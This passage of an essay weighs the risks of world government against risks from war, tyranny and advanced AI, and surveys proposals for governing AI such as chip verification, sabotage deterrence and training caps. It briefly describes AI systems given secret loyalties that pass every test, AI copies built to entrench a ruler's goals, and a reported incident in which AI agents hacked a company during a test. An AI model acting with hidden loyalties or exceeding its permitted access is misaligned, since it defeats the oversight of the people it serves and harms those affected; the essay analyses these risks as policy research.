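The oldest argument for world government, that it would end war between great powers, supports only a modest reduction in risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that about a tenth of existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers did not go to war. That would lower his estimate of the total risk from one in six, or about 17 per cent, to 15 per cent. A 2 per cent risk from the transition would cancel that gain, even with no chance of tyranny. To bring G down to 5 per cent, a world government would also have to prevent most disasters from AI and engineered diseases. It might do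 so by ending the rivalry that makes countries hurry, but this benefit is much less certain than peace.

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a powerful global government would add to existential risk. If this is right, G is higher than A, and even a constitution that made tyranny impossible would not justify creating one.

### Caplan's estimate of permanent tyranny

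Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have estimated the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he gave a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent, 250 times as high, if only one country remains.

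Caplan describes these numbers as guesswork. They rest on his argument that totalitarian regimes softened because freer countries existed, which he supports with only a handful of cases. They are also hard to reconcile. He writes that a world government will probably emerge gradually over the next few centuries. If there is even a 50 per cent chance that this leaves only one country, his figure of 25 per cent implies an overall risk of at least 12.5 per cent, well above the 5 per cent he gives. He may, however, mean a loose world government under which countries keep some independence.

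His 25 per cent also covers a thousand years, whereas A and G cover one century. If the danger were spread evenly, it would be slightly less than 3 per cent a century. In the starting case, the total risk would then be much lower with a world government, at about 9 per cent compared with 15 per cent without one.

Caplan would reject that result because he thinks A is much lower. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he worries that exaggerated fears will lead people to create a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He therefore disagrees with supporters of world government at least as much about the danger of the present world as about the danger of tyranny.

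They may also disagree about w. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make w greater than 1. Totalitarian regimes have killed a smaller share of their people than an existential catastrophe would. Even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest such regime in proportion to population, three-quarters of the people were still alive after three years. Most of the harm from a permanent tyranny would come from its permanence. If it collapsed after two centuries, it would be much less bad than extinction.

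The value of w also depends on what A measures. Most of the surveys ask about a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors could probably rebuild. A permanent tyranny might be several times worse. If A comes from these surveys, w should therefore be higher than if A counts only extinction, and the limit on K should be lower.

### War and killing by governments

The history of violence offers some evidence about both G and K. PRIO's *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that organised violence killed about 245,000 people in 2025. About 153,000 of them died in the 65 conflicts that involved at least one state, the highest number of such conflicts since records began in 1946. Only eight of these conflicts were international, up from four the year before, but they included the deadliest, Russia's war in Ukraine, which accounted for about 62 per cent of deaths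 in conflicts involving states (KNAU, 2026). A world government able to prevent wars between countries would therefore have saved many lives in 2025, but most of that year's conflicts were within countries.

Armed groups and governments also killed about 76,500 civilians in deliberate attacks, compared with 14,200 in 2024. PRIO attributes the increase to Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, massacred civilians in El Fasher. An earlier Sudanese government created this force, so the massacre is evidence of the danger both of a state losing control and of arming brutal allies.

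One year of data is a poor guide to catastrophe, because a few enormous events account for most deaths. Critics of strong government often cite the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle.

Many scholars think Rummel's totals are too high. He collected high and low estimates from published works of very uneven quality and chose a figure between them. His total for the Soviet Union was about 62 million, whereas Caplan, a critic of communism, uses 20 million. In a 2004 article, the historian Tomislav Dulić found that Rummel had greatly overstated the killing in communist Yugoslavia by relying on poor sources. Rummel later raised his own total for the century to 262 million, after adding the famine under Mao and many more deaths under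 colonial rule. Much of the dispute is therefore about which deaths to count as murder.

Caplan's figures for deaths under the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China, which are among the lower estimates, add up to 110 million. But most of the Nazis' victims lived in countries that Germany had invaded, so a world government that prevented the Second World War would have saved most of them. The famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward is better evidence for the critics, because it killed about 30 million people in peacetime, under a government that faced no serious challenge at home.

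Over a longer period, states may have made life safer. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker compared skeletons from 21 sites where people had lived without a state. On average, about 15 per cent had died violently. He put the figure for the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, including genocides and man-made famines. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list consisted largely of unusually violent places.

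A broader 2023 study led by the economic historian Joerg Baten examined 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Violent injuries became less common as early states grew stronger, then more common again in a later period of drought and expanding empires. States seem to have reduced violence when they kept order at home, but not always when they conquered their neighbours.

It is also unclear whether the absence of great-power war since 1945 is a lasting change. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that this peace would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from a lucky gap between large wars. A supporter of world government therefore has some reason to use a high value for A. The record is much less useful for estimating K, because every tyrant so far has had foreign rivals.

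### How advanced AI could make tyranny last

Secret policing used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, and even more informers. AI can read messages and listen to calls without human staff, so a government could watch far more people at much lower cost. But Caplan doubted that surveillance alone would make a regime last longer, and the East German government collapsed while the Stasi was near its largest size.

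Rulers have also needed people willing to use force. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to attack, and the coup failed within three days. But such refusals are not a reliable safeguard. In Beijing in 1989, one general refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the government found others who would.

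Advanced AI could remove even this safeguard, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that an army's machines passed every test and later obeyed someone else. A few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

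A ruler who took power this way would still grow old and need a successor, which Caplan regarded as the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how AI might solve this problem. The ruler could train AI systems to understand and pursue a detailed set of goals, then store many copies in different places. If one copy changed, the others could detect the change and reverse it. New officials would be copies of the old ones, so no secret reformer could rise through the ranks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided it could defeat any rival.

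Their argument is about what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It also assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. If they can't, the ruler could lose control of the AI too, and the risk would be catastrophe rather than tyranny. The same methods might protect a free constitution if developers trained AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and nobody could secretly retrain them.

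80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers a permanent totalitarian regime not particularly likely, because its rulers would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. A world government that turned tyrannical would face no resistance from abroad, so AI probably raises K more than it raises the risk of permanent tyranny among separate states.

But a world of separate states carries some risk of tyranny too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. A few totalitarian states might also divide the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Caplan thought this arrangement could last, because none of their officials would see a free country. Bostrom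 suggested in his 2006 article "What is a Singleton?" that one country or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would end its monopoly on the breakthrough too soon.

Only the additional risk of tyranny should count against a world government. Suppose the chance of permanent tyranny is 12 per cent under a world government and 4 per cent under separate states. The additional risk is therefore 8 percentage points, and with the other numbers from the starting case, the world government is better after all.

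The makeup of a world government's armed forces would affect whether it lowered the total risk. A world police force made up only of humans might refuse a tyrant's orders, but it might also lose to a country that had secretly built an army of machines. Requiring an all-human force could therefore make the government safer for its citizens but less able to keep the peace.

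## How a world government could come about, and the dangers on the way

The danger of creating a world government depends on how it comes about. States could agree to it, or a dominant power could force it on them. It could also grow over centuries from existing trends, or the first project to build a decisive technology could become a world government without fully intending to.

### By consent

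In the late 1940s world government was a respectable cause in American politics. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the UN into a world government with power over every country's armed forces, including their own, and 24 per cent were against it. Several campaign groups merged in 1947 as the United World Federalists, which soon had nearly 50,000 members. About twenty state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of a world federation. In June 1949 supporters in Congress introduced a resolution that would make it an aim of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. The resolution eventually had 111 sponsors in the House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and about twenty in the Senate.

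Neither chamber adopted it. The State Department opposed it, and supporters of world government disagreed about what to build. According to Inkstick, the Oak Ridge scientists were already asking in 1945 whether to found a world government at once or let the UN grow into one. By 1950 senators were also considering a rival plan for a union of Atlantic democracies. The Korean War began that June, and American troops were soon fighting a Soviet-equipped army. Anti-communist campaigners accused the federalists of disloyalty, and many of the state legislatures withdrew their resolutions. In 1952 Congress barred American contributions to any international organisation that promoted "one world government or one world citizenship".

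Support collapsed so quickly partly because it had required so little of supporters. The 1949 resolution named a distant aim and did not commit the United States to giving up any soldiers. Many of its sponsors also voted for military aid to Western Europe that year. Fear of another war had made world government popular, and once Americans expected to fight the Soviet Union, the same fear made them want a stronger army.

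The UN Charter provides a legal way to begin moving toward a world government. In 1945 smaller countries that disliked the veto won a clause, Article 109, under which members can call a conference to review the Charter. Calling one requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council (originally seven), and no country can veto the decision. In 1955 the Assembly voted to hold such a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose one. More than seventy years later, no conference has met. Any changes a conference proposed would need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of those five could still prevent its own veto from being abolished.

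The American founders got around a similar obstacle. Under the Articles of Confederation, all thirteen states had to approve any amendment. The convention of 1787 ignored this rule and declared that once nine states had ratified its new constitution, it would take effect among the states that had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, ratifying just after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Einstein's plan to start without the Soviet Union followed the same logic. But Rhode Island was a tiny state surrounded by members of the new union, whereas a great power can fight and can live without the others' trade for a long time.

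Other unions give only limited encouragement. Like Niebuhr, the political scientist William Riker emphasised common enemies. He argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations form when leaders face a military threat or see a chance to expand. Unions formed for weaker reasons have often been short-lived. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and separated in 1961, the West Indies Federation lasted four years, and Singapore was part of Malaysia for less than two years.

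The European Union is the most hopeful example. In 1951 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which the French foreign minister Robert Schuman hoped would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible", as Jebari and Adler recall. The next year the same six signed a treaty to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954, even though the Soviet threat gave the six countries the kind of outside enemy that Riker thought necessary. Former enemies can evidently agree to share control of a dangerous industry. This supports the idea of an authority over one technology more than the idea of a world government, which would also need control of the armies.

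### What the public wants

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested many scholars' assumption that people would reject a world government. It surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have 54 per cent of the world's population. Between 2018 and 2021, each respondent received one randomly chosen description of a world government and rated it on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

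| Description of the world government | Support if each country counts equally | Support weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Deals only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Deals only with global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, and deals only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 69% | 72% |
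| Democratic, and deals only with global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Most people in 16 of the 17 countries supported a democratic world government limited to global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace. The exception was the United States, where 55 per cent of those who answered opposed it, and 70 per cent opposed a world government when given no details about it. Support was next lowest in Russia, at 56 per cent. In general, Ghassim and Pauli found less support in richer, freer and more powerful countries. The low support in the United States and Russia makes the route by consent harder, because they have by far the most nuclear weapons.

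The survey shows that most people are not repelled by the idea, but it does not show that they would vote for it. The questions did not mention that a world government might tax respondents, outvote their country or take over its army. The scale had no neutral point, and most respondents had no "don't know" option, though they could skip the question, and nearly a third of the Americans did. Gallup's 1946 question did mention the armed forces, yet more Americans said yes to it than to any version offered in 2019. Opinion on world government seems to depend heavily on recent events.

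Sincere public support may also have little effect on governments. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) found no sign that people in the United States and four Western European countries were exaggerating their support for a costly global climate scheme, yet politicians there rarely discuss such ideas. Ghassim, in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, adds that most people do not regard present global governance as highly undemocratic, so they may feel no urgent need to replace it.

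Some supporters expect a disaster to make world government seem urgent. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. But after the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 which says that it gives the organisation no power over national laws. A disaster bad enough to change their minds might be the kind that a world government is supposed to prevent.

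### By threat: Russell and the American monopoly

In *The Atomic Bomb*, Bertrand Russell (1945) proposed an international authority with sole control of uranium and atomic bombs, but dismissed the idea as Utopian, doubting that the great powers would ever consent. He thought the United States could instead use its "temporary superiority" to make every other country disarm or join it in a close alliance, which would be less desirable but still better than the end of civilisation. If "one or two wars were necessary", he wrote, "they would be brief". He did not expect the United States to take this course, because he thought respect for international justice would hold it back.

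Over the next three years Russell turned this possibility into a proposal. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join and add that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought the Soviet government would probably give way, but by May 1948 he no longer thought so. In a private letter to Walter Marseille, a psychoanalyst in California, he wrote that war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worthwhile. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed putting pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan.

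Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported a preventive war. In 1953 he called the story "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter the following year. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had wanted to press the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing. He then said he had completely forgotten this view, and in the early 1960s he claimed to have expressed it only in private, although several of his speeches were in print. According to Hayhurst, he eventually called it "the worst thing" he had ever said.

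Scholars still disagree about what Russell was advocating. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it, and that his critics left out his "ifs". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, thinks he did support a conditional form of preventive war, but a less warlike one than people usually attribute to him, because until 1948 he expected the threat to succeed. Both are right that he never publicly called for an immediate attack. That offers limited reassurance, because a threat of war works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out. As Russell said in the BBC interview, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

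Russell was probably wrong that a war with the Soviet Union would be short. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was strong enough to overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down even when they wanted to. Blitz criticises Russell for never answering Kennan.

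American officials rejected preventive war in NSC-68, their main strategy paper of 1950, partly because it would be hard to create "a satisfactory international order" afterward. A world government founded through such a war would have had to rule the survivors and keep them from ever building a bomb.

### By long-run tendency

Alexander Wendt thinks a world empire would eventually fall apart but that a world state will come anyway. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could still control their own culture and economy, and could keep their armies provided these acted on common decisions.

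Wendt starts from the philosopher Hegel's idea that people fight for recognition as well as safety. To recognise people is to accept that they have rights and that one may not kill them at will. Those who lack recognition struggle for it, sometimes at the cost of their lives, so an order that denies it to them is unstable. Meanwhile, the rivalry between states makes weapons steadily more destructive and the struggle more expensive. Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages:

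1. A system of states, in which no state recognises another's right to exist.
2. A society of states, which recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. A world society, in which states settle disputes peacefully and respect the lives of foreigners.
4. Collective security, in which all states defend any member that comes under attack.
5. A world state, which makes these duties enforceable.

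Each stage leaves a problem that the next one solves. For example, limited wars still kill people who have nothing to gain from them, and a peaceful world society cannot stop one aggressive state. Under collective security, any member can leave and rearm. Wendt thinks history may go backwards for a time but will always move forward again, because only a world state that treats its members as equals gives everyone secure recognition.

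His most striking evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It has about 200 today. But most of that decline came through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous. The number also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, and the UN has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

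Wendt admits that the great powers are the greatest obstacle, since they are strong enough to ignore demands for recognition. But he argues that weaker countries and groups will acquire more destructive weapons, or unite into new great powers, until the existing powers find it safer to accept a common law. The great powers might also respond as they have to North Korea, with sanctions, missile defences and larger arsenals.

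Vaughn Shannon's more basic objection, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), is that Wendt neglects human choice while also relying on it. Wendt became known for the view that "anarchy is what states make of it", so it is odd for him to argue that all states must eventually make the same thing of it. His theory is also very hard to refute, because he can count any setback as temporary.

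Even if Wendt is right, the process may not finish in time. He compares it to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for 200 years is about 13 per cent. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might help unite the world.

Jebari and Adler do not rely on Wendt alone. They review three schools of international relations and conclude that some world system of governance will probably emerge:

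- Realists, who think states care most about survival, have usually expected anarchy to continue. But after 1945 some of them argued that nuclear weapons left states unable to protect their people separately. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire. Deudney expects mutual restraints instead.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war between states becomes practically impossible, as it has inside the EU.
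- Constructivists, who think that ideas and identities shape what states want, include Wendt.

These theorists predict quite different things, which weakens any claim that rival schools agree. Burnham's empire would rule by force, while the liberals' union would leave every state with its own army. Other realists expect neither. John Mearsheimer argues that states use institutions to serve their own interests, and that oceans prevent any country from dominating the whole world. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyber weapons have made oceans less of a barrier. Their reply addresses his argument about conquest, but they leave the liberals to answer his doubts about institutions.

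They think a world government is more likely to take a few centuries than a few thousand years, because trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022 and international institutions have multiplied. But trade was already about 61 per cent of world output in 2008, so most of the growth came before then. Britain and Germany were also major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

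### By technological lead

A decisive invention could create a world government much faster. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, describes how this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The research group Forethought published the note as unfinished work.

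Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI can improve itself very quickly, the project may soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might use them to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one, and it would give up power only if it chose to.

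An AGI project could become a world government only if its developers could make AGI obey them, and if progress were fast, lasted a long time and stayed concentrated in that project. A private company is the least likely kind of organisation to become one, because its own government could watch it and seize it. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, but they would find it harder to restrain a group of governments that controlled the whole supply chain.

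Forethought tentatively concludes that, if this scenario is a serious possibility, it strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. A project open to every country might be more representative, but the United States would probably refuse to join and go ahead alone. Forethought also argues that the greatest danger is rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while extending the vote to all 8 billion increases it only another 80-fold. This is a fair point about the danger of dictatorship, but an electorate of 100 million would still leave billions of people without representation.

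The coalition's members would have fixed votes, weighted roughly by population. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The votes would be fixed because a country might otherwise seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Members would have to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years, when AI could help them design something better.

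The precedent is Intelsat, a consortium that several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a limit of 40 per cent when permanent rules took effect in 1973. That is encouraging, but Intelsat's members could have built their own satellites if the talks had failed. Members of an AGI coalition might have no such alternative if one of them had gained control of the coalition's systems.

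The most serious objection is that countries outside the coalition would have reason to strike before it became too strong. The note accepts that they might steal the AI, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. Suppose an excluded power thinks there is a chance d that the project will dominate it, and that this would cost it L. An attack would cost C and stop the project with probability s. The attack is worthwhile if

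s × d × L > C

If s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 30, the excluded power should attack once d exceeds 60 per cent. But if it believed that the coalition would respect its independence and share the benefits, it might put L at only 50, and an attack would not be worthwhile even if domination were certain.

Forethought gives essentially this answer. The coalition should offer excluded countries major benefits and "credible reassurances that they won't have their sovereignty violated", though it should be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Such a promise would be hard to make credible, because if the project became as powerful as the note describes, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. An excluded government that thought there was an even chance of betrayal would put L at about 75 and attack once d passed 80 per cent.

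The reassurances would therefore have to include something the coalition could not easily take back, such as foreign inspectors at its data centres from the start, or a share for rivals in decisions about how its AI behaves. Either would give rivals some of the access or influence that the coalition was meant to deny them. The Soviet Union had no such assurance during the American nuclear monopoly, but it had its own bomb within four years, and a country excluded from an AGI project might not expect to have that long.

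## Advanced AI: which of the approaches fits

Foreign inspectors at data centres would reassure a rival only if they could tell what the computers were doing. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on that ability, whether from arms-control specialists, advocates of limits on research or supporters of a new world agency.

The proposals address different dangers. Someone might use AI to design a virus, a government might let it choose targets in a war, or developers might lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The panel cited an incident that summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, during a test by OpenAI,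 the developer of ChatGPT. Aguirre (2026) goes too far in *Statement* by treating such incidents as proof that companies have already lost control of their products, but the incident does show that an AI system can do damage even if nobody built it as a weapon.

### Limits on military uses

Since 2014, governments have held UN meetings on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the progress halting at best. Diplomats could not agree on what counts as such a weapon or how much human control is "meaningful", and the countries best able to build the weapons tended to be the least willing to limit them.

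On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

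The rules could follow the 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict what the rest could be used against, where and for how long. Inspectors could hardly check compliance in advance, because a drone that waits for its operator's command and one that does not may differ only in their software. Investigators would have to judge from what a weapon had done, which is also difficult. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes the information scientist Kentaro Toyama as saying that a Russian drone, "seemingly using AI", had chosen a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians.

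A narrower rule would keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean anything from approving each target to only turning the system on. Neither side can check whether the other keeps its promises, but the nuclear promise may hold anyway, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. Even so, negotiators at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cut every reference to AI from their draft, as Shaw and colleagues report.

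These limits would make war less dangerous, but they would not cover a company that trained a superintelligence for commercial use and then lost control of it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring any country from trying to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building a superintelligence that would put it beyond challenge, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and quietly corrupting the software, then attack the power supply over the internet, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason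 to try.

The three authors think that the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which steps would provoke an attack, and build large data centres far from cities so that bombing them would kill fewer people.

This scheme resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but here a government would have to strike first, relying on its spies' estimate of what a rival was about to achieve. Hidden missiles made nuclear deterrence safer, but this scheme needs both sides' data centres to stay easy to find and destroy, so either side could weaken it by building secretly or underground.

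The condition for an attack by a country excluded from an AI project, s × d × L > C, applies here too. Suppose the chance of being dominated, d, is 75 per cent, the loss, L, is 100 and the cost of attacking, C, is 30. If the project has one site and saboteurs have a 60 per cent chance, s, of disabling it, then s × d × L is 45 and the threat is believable. If the project has full copies at three sites and saboteurs must disable all of them, s falls to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. The product is then about 16, and the rival would not attack.

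*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an almost opposite proposal by Baum and colleagues (2022), in which countries would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure. The threat would discourage sabotage, but it would also protect a project that was about to get out of control.

### Why computer chips are the proposed equivalent of uranium

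Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a huge amount of data. They measure the work in simple calculations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. The data and methods are easy to copy and hide, but the calculations need thousands of specialised chips working together for months.

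Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips.

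Inspectors at a chip factory could use the same kind of accounting as the IAEA. They would count the silicon wafers going in and the working chips coming out, and record every chip's serial number and every sale. Later audits would check that randomly chosen chips were still where their owners said. As at a plutonium plant, small percentage errors would matter at large scale. If a factory made five million chips a year and the inspectors' count of faulty chips could be off by 1 per cent of that total, 50,000 working chips could go missing unnoticed.

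Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. It is harder to find out what a known data centre is doing. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Yonadav Shavit, who proposed this method in 2023, also suggested that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat a few steps to see whether the fingerprints matched.

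Random checks can be very effective. If a fraction f of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors test n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are misused and inspectors test 300, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is about 95 per cent, however large the data centre is. But this works only for chip that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Inspectors starting a register today would also have to find the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

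| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of secret use | Radiation and stray particles | No radiation, but large sites need a lot of power |
| Amount that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | No fixed amount, and less as methods improve |
| Using the finished product | Every further bomb needs more material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free |
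| Civilian use | Mainly power, research and medicine | Most of the economy |

The second row probably describes the most serious weakness. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Four more years at that rate would bring six more halvings, and developers could do with 1 FLOP what now takes 64. A limit that was safe at the start might be useless by then. Uranium inspectors do not have this problem, because physics sets a minimum amount needed for a bomb. Belfield acknowledges that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if methods improved a great deal, or if developers learned to train large models on small groups of chips in many places.

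Chip controls can delay the creation of a dangerous model but do little to stop its spread once a company publishes its weights, because people can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train and nobody can recall the copies. Commercial use also makes checks harder. The same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army, so inspectors could learn secrets unrelated to AI safety, the problem that puts a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Training has also become more like ordinary use, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and learn from the results.

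### Caps on training and research

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. People could go on using existing AI applications that were safe. The main limits are:

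- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and accept monitoring.
- Further training of a finished model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Owners of a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, must register it and let inspectors monitor it.

These numbers are consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A person with an unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments but could not practically exceed the main limit. A hundred such clusters could reach that limit in about two weeks if someone linked them over the internet and overcame the slow connections.

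Verification would begin at the chip factories, which would send new chips only to monitored sites. Inspectors would check how data centres used their chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres. Because better methods would undermine the caps, the agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Governments would enforce this ban through national law, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Coalition members could act against a country that pressed ahead, disabling its hardware if necessary.

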